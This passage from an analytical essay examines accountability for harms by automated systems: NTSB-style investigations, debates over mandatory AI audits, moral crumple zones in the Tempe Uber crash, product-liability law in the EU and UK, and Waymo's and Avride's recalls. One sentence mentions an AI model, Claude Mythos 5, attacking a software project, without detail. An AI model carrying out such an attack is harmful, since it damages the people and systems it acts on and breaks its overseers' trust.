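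A company's engineers can explain in an hour what an outsider might need months to work out. Without Uber's help, the investigators of the Tempe crash could not easily have reconstructed how the software's labels changed. But those engineers also have an interest in what the investigators conclude. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of aviation investigations, RAND warned that parties to an investigation may later face lawsuits over the same accident, and urged the NTSB to make more use of independent experts.

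Several rules for parties to an NTSB investigation help protect its independence. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information about the investigation without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published its own account of the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB, which can issue subpoenas, finished the investigation without Tesla as a party.

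Parties with opposing interests can also check one another. After an air crash, the engine maker has a strong incentive to correct a misleading account from the airline. Uber and Volvo were in a similar position after the Tempe crash, since Volvo gained by showing that its braking system would probably have prevented it. This protection is weaker when a single company builds the model, runs it and stores the logs.

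The National Transportation Safety Board cannot punish anyone, which leaves enforcement to others but makes it easier for engineers to speak freely, because they are not helping the board set a penalty.

Politicians can still influence the NTSB even though it is publicly funded. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

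AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but when it investigated Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, its own decisions had helped cause the attack. An agency like the NTSB would not run the tests, just as the NTSB does not operate aircraft. It would suit serious incidents better than routine audits, however. The NTSB studies a small number of accidents in depth, often for a year or more, and a developer may release several models in that time.

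### The case against mandatory audits

Opponents of compulsory audits doubt that enough people are qualified to do them. By the end of 2025, outside reviews of frontier AI had reached only the lowest assurance level. If a law required every large developer to hire an auditor at once, some would hire firms that knew accounting or ordinary cybersecurity and little about AI models. The shortage also makes independent auditors harder to find, because the people who know most about these systems often come from the companies that build them.

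Auditors also lack settled standards. Citizen Portal reports that, at a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysis lists other industry groups among the opponents. But the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation with no such interest, sees the same problem. CDT mostly favours outside assessment because it could reduce conflicts of interest, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

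One reply is that the shortage will last as long as nobody has to buy audits, because firms will not train specialists for a market that may never exist. Illinois gives firms until 2028 to prepare, and the FRONTIER Act would not require licensed assessments until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity was licensed. On the point about standards, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's decision to license verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because this lets methods change along with the models. But if each verifier proposes its own methods, as the bill allows, a developer can choose the verifier whose methods suit it. The Commerce Department would therefore need officials who can recognise weak plans and reject them.

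The objection about standards also applies more strongly to some audits than others. An auditor could check today whether a laboratory ran the tests described in its own framework and reported the results accurately, since this is mostly a matter of record. A government could then repeat a sample of the checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Deciding whether the laboratory's safeguards are adequate still requires judgement. The compliance audits in Illinois are therefore easier to defend at present than the federal bill's judgements of adequacy, even though they demand less of developers.

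Capture is the danger that the industry will come to control the people who are supposed to check it. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, and rivals may expose one another's self-serving proposals. But rivals also share an interest in cheap, undemanding audits. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission and focuses instead on the auditors' qualifications.

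Opponents also fear that a weak audit may do more harm than no audit, because people will trust the result. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious safety problem and auditors never raise a false alarm. The invented figures below show how much a clean report should reassure a reader.

| Share of serious problems the auditor finds | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
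| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

A clean report from the weakest auditor barely changes the odds that a system has a problem, but a hospital or a city that mistakes it for a report from an auditor that finds 90% of problems may buy a system it would otherwise have avoided. Labels that state an audit's level of assurance would help prevent this. Repeat checks would also help, because they are the only way to learn whether an auditor finds 90% of problems or 10%, to use the table's figures.

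If a developer is sued over harm caused by its system, California's SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This guards against one form of false assurance, because the injured person can still show that the outside auditor examined the wrong things.

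## Who answers for the harm, and whether the fault is corrected

The argument's fifth premise is that a forum can impose consequences on a named party. Finding the causes of a harm does not settle who that party should be. The NTSB attributed the Tempe crash to the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and a state department, each of which could have acted differently. To choose among them, a forum also has to decide who had a duty to prevent the harm and how much care they owed. The answer depends partly on the forum's purpose. A civil court compensating a family can order a company that was only partly at fault to pay, while a criminal court usually needs proof of serious personal fault.

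### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure can wrongly fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

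One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish points out that they had little practice flying by hand because of automation, and then had to take control at the hardest moment.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how common it is. A case fits the pattern only if most of the blame falls on the operator and other people had more control over the danger. Elish does not argue that operators never make mistakes.

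### The prosecution after Tempe

In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for Yavapai County, Arizona, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. She did not explain her reasoning in detail, and the NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months later. In 2020 a grand jury in neighbouring Maricopa County indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

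Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms. But prosecutors charged nobody for removing the second operator, disabling the Volvo's automatic braking or failing to check the videos of operators. Vasquez controlled none of those decisions, so the outcome fits Elish's description well.

There is still a good case for holding Vasquez responsible too. Uber employed her to catch the software's mistakes and had trained her not to use a phone. Her task was to watch the road, as every driver must, which is easier than interpreting conflicting instruments in an emergency, as the pilots of Flight 447 had to. Complacency explains why attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a television programme. Operators would also have less reason to watch the road if they faced no consequences for doing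 this.

Vasquez's lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme and had looked down to check work messages. Because she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, no jury decided between the two accounts. Even if the worst account of her conduct is true, blaming her does not make Uber less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount. Under Kiener's view of answerability, Vasquez and Uber both owed an explanation. The main problem with the Tempe prosecution is that it did not extend to Uber.

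Criminal law is likely to hold an individual responsible rather than the company. It is much easier to prove that one person looked at a phone than that a large company was criminally careless, especially when no single manager made all the relevant decisions.

### Negligence, product liability and penalties

Civil law has better ways to hold a company liable. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so an operator's mistake can make the company liable instead of shielding it.

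The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose Molly's taxi company could slow its cars near schools at dusk for $200,000 a year in lost fares, and that this would remove a one-in-20 yearly chance of a $10 million injury. The expected loss is $500,000, so the company should have slowed its cars. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but the formula shows why documents matter. A company whose supplier had told it that the detector missed 30% of children in low light could not easily claim that it thought *P* was tiny.

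Product liability concerns the product rather than the defendant's conduct. In the United States, a claimant can argue that a product departed from its design, that the design was unsafe, or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. Many courts require a claimant who alleges an unsafe design to identify a reasonable alternative design, which is hard without an expert and the developer's records. A jury can also divide fault between a person and a company, as in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned a third to Tesla.

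Regulators can fine a company, suspend its permit or order a recall without waiting for a victim to sue. Their penalties aren't always for the harm itself. Cruise's fines, for example, were for misleading officials about the crash.

### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, ties documentation to liability more closely. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has tested it yet. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

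Suppose a taxi covered by the directive hit Molly in Germany. Her parents would first have to present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as a police report and her medical records. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer did not comply, the court would have to presume that the taxi was defective. The manufacturer could try to rebut that presumption, but withholding the log would no longer leave the parents without a case.

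A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend this presumption to products that lack a logging function required by law. A further presumption helps when the failure lies in a trained model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so Molly's parents would not have to explain how a neural network classified her as a shadow.

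One weakness of the disclosure rule is that a company can hand over only the records it has. A developer that never tested its detector on children at dusk has no damaging report to disclose. Where no other law requires testing or record-keeping, the directive could even discourage companies from writing things down, although the presumption for complex cases reduces the benefit of keeping no records. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A job applicant rejected by a biased system would have to rely on another law.

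### Britain's authorised companies

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before any crash happens. To get the vehicle authorised, a company must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for keeping its driving safe and legal. The government's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the authorities can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend the authorisation.

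While the automation is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot generally be prosecuted for how the car drives. A licensed operator has separate duties for journeys when nobody in the car is in charge. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and the offence is more serious if this leads to death or serious injury.

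This removes much of the moral crumple zone, because the company cannot blame the person in the seat for not watching. But that person could be blamed again after the car asks them to take over, since their immunity ends if they fail to respond in time. The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising a test car, and a safety driver in a British trial remains legally responsible for the driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so its penalties have yet to be tested.

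### Waymo and the school buses

A fault may remain uncorrected even after a forum has identified the right company. In the best-documented recent example, no one was injured. Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and wait until it has finished.

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after news coverage of a Waymo taxi in Atlanta. The taxi had stopped for a school bus, then driven around it near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

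School buses in Austin carry cameras, and by late November the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's robotaxis. It asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it would stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

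NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, contains Waymo's account of a software fault in 3,067 vehicles. A release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then concluded that they were blocking a bus and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the report was filed. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

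The recall therefore required no further repair. It was still useful because it put the supposed cause and the repair date on the public record, where others could check them against later incidents.

By January the Austin district had counted 23 violations, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The taxi sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus.

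The agent could easily become another moral crumple zone. The taxi had been waiting until the agent's wrong answer arrived, and would probably not have passed the bus without it. But Waymo decided when its cars should ask for help, what the agent could see, and whether one mistaken reply could make a waiting car proceed. An investigator would want to know how often agents answered such questions wrongly and whether Waymo checked. In the agent's defence, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to Waymo.

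The incident also shows how a repair can address one cause of a danger without removing the danger. In its recall report, Waymo blamed software that tried to avoid blocking the bus, but the immediate trigger on 12 January was a human answer. That incident alone does not prove that the November update failed to work as designed, but it suggests that Waymo had defined the fault too narrowly if the aim was to stop its taxis passing school buses.

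The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. By March it had not determined a cause, but it intended to recommend changes. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed.

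Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could have occurred between November and March. If true, the lack of citations is also meaningful evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within 51 days. At that rate, Waymo would average between six and seven in four weeks of term, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 700. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the schools were closed for much of the summer. A count of every stopped school bus the cars met, and of how many they passed, would be much better evidence, and Waymo is best placed to produce it.

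The immediate penalties were small. Bot Mutiny mentions tickets of $300 each, which would total $5,700 even if each of the first 19 violations led to a ticket. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from state regulators. He suggests a points system that would force a company to suspend some operations after repeated violations. Regulators would have to adjust the points for mileage, since a fleet of 3,000 cars will commit more violations than one driver even if it drives better. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times that of human drivers, but he gives no detailed calculation.

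Waymo has shown that it can restrict its service while it works on a repair. According to NHTSA, in 2026 it recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water, and limited where and when they ran in bad weather until it had a full remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars could enter closed construction zones. The Austin district had asked for the same kind of precaution.

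### Avride's recall

Avride, a smaller company that offers rides through Uber in Dallas, filed its recall after an investigation that began with its own crash reports. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in the driver's seat. One allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's investigators had watched video of every crash. The agency's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects.

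To answer detailed questions that NHTSA sent in June, Avride reviewed the crashes and its records of near misses and times the automation had disengaged. It filed a recall for 223 vehicles on 19 August. By then, as with Waymo, most of the repair was done. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride had finished installing the main updates on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. A further update, to warn operators of an impending collision, was still reaching the cars in August.

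The investigation therefore did not prompt the main repair, but it made Avride examine the incidents as a group and declare a safety defect. Avride also acknowledged that its software could change lanes with too little warning for the operator to intervene in time. That admission would make it much harder to blame Avride's operators for these crashes, and Uber's operator in Tempe had no similar admission to cite.

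The recall covers dangerous sideways movements, but not the failures to slow down or to avoid stationary objects that NHTSA also listed. Avride attributes the fault to "scenario-dependent constraints" that could lead the software to make inaccurate manoeuvres with high confidence. That describes what went wrong without explaining why, so it gives outsiders less to check than Waymo's account of a particular software release.

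### What became of the Tempe recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash and tracks what happens to them. The table gives their status on the NTSB page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated on 21 April 2026, and on an earlier NTSB page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Number | Addressed to | Request | Status |
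|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated driving on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts review the applications | Open, awaiting response |
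| H-19-51 | Association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to do the same as Arizona | Closed in December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

Uber had sold its self-driving division by the time the NTSB closed its recommendation to the company. The two recommendations to NHTSA would have affected the whole industry. NHTSA (2020) declined them in a letter dated 6 March 2020, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such reports and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach. The NTSB did not grant NHTSA's request to classify this as an acceptable response.

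NHTSA had a point about evaluation, because there was no agreed test of whether an automated car was safe enough, but that is a better argument against H-19-48 than against H-19-47. A company can describe how it supervises its operators before anyone agrees on how to score the description, and after a crash investigators could compare it with what the company did. Some parts of the description are also easy to evaluate. An official reading a truthful report from Uber in 2017 would not have needed an industry standard to ask why nobody routinely checked the videos.

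The voluntary reports were a poor substitute. By November 2019, 16 companies had filed one, and an NTSB investigator said that some "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). In a later recommendation, H-20-10, the NTSB asked NHTSA to check how well developers' plans dealt with school buses. It rates NHTSA's response to that recommendation unacceptable too. Such a check might not have prevented the violations in Austin, because Waymo introduced the fault in an update years later, but it could have made Waymo explain how it tested each new release around school buses.

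In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national programme, also voluntary, for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA cited comments from companies suggesting that few would take part, and comments from safety advocates who thought a voluntary scheme too weak.

Congress has considered requiring more than the self-assessments the NTSB asked for. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.
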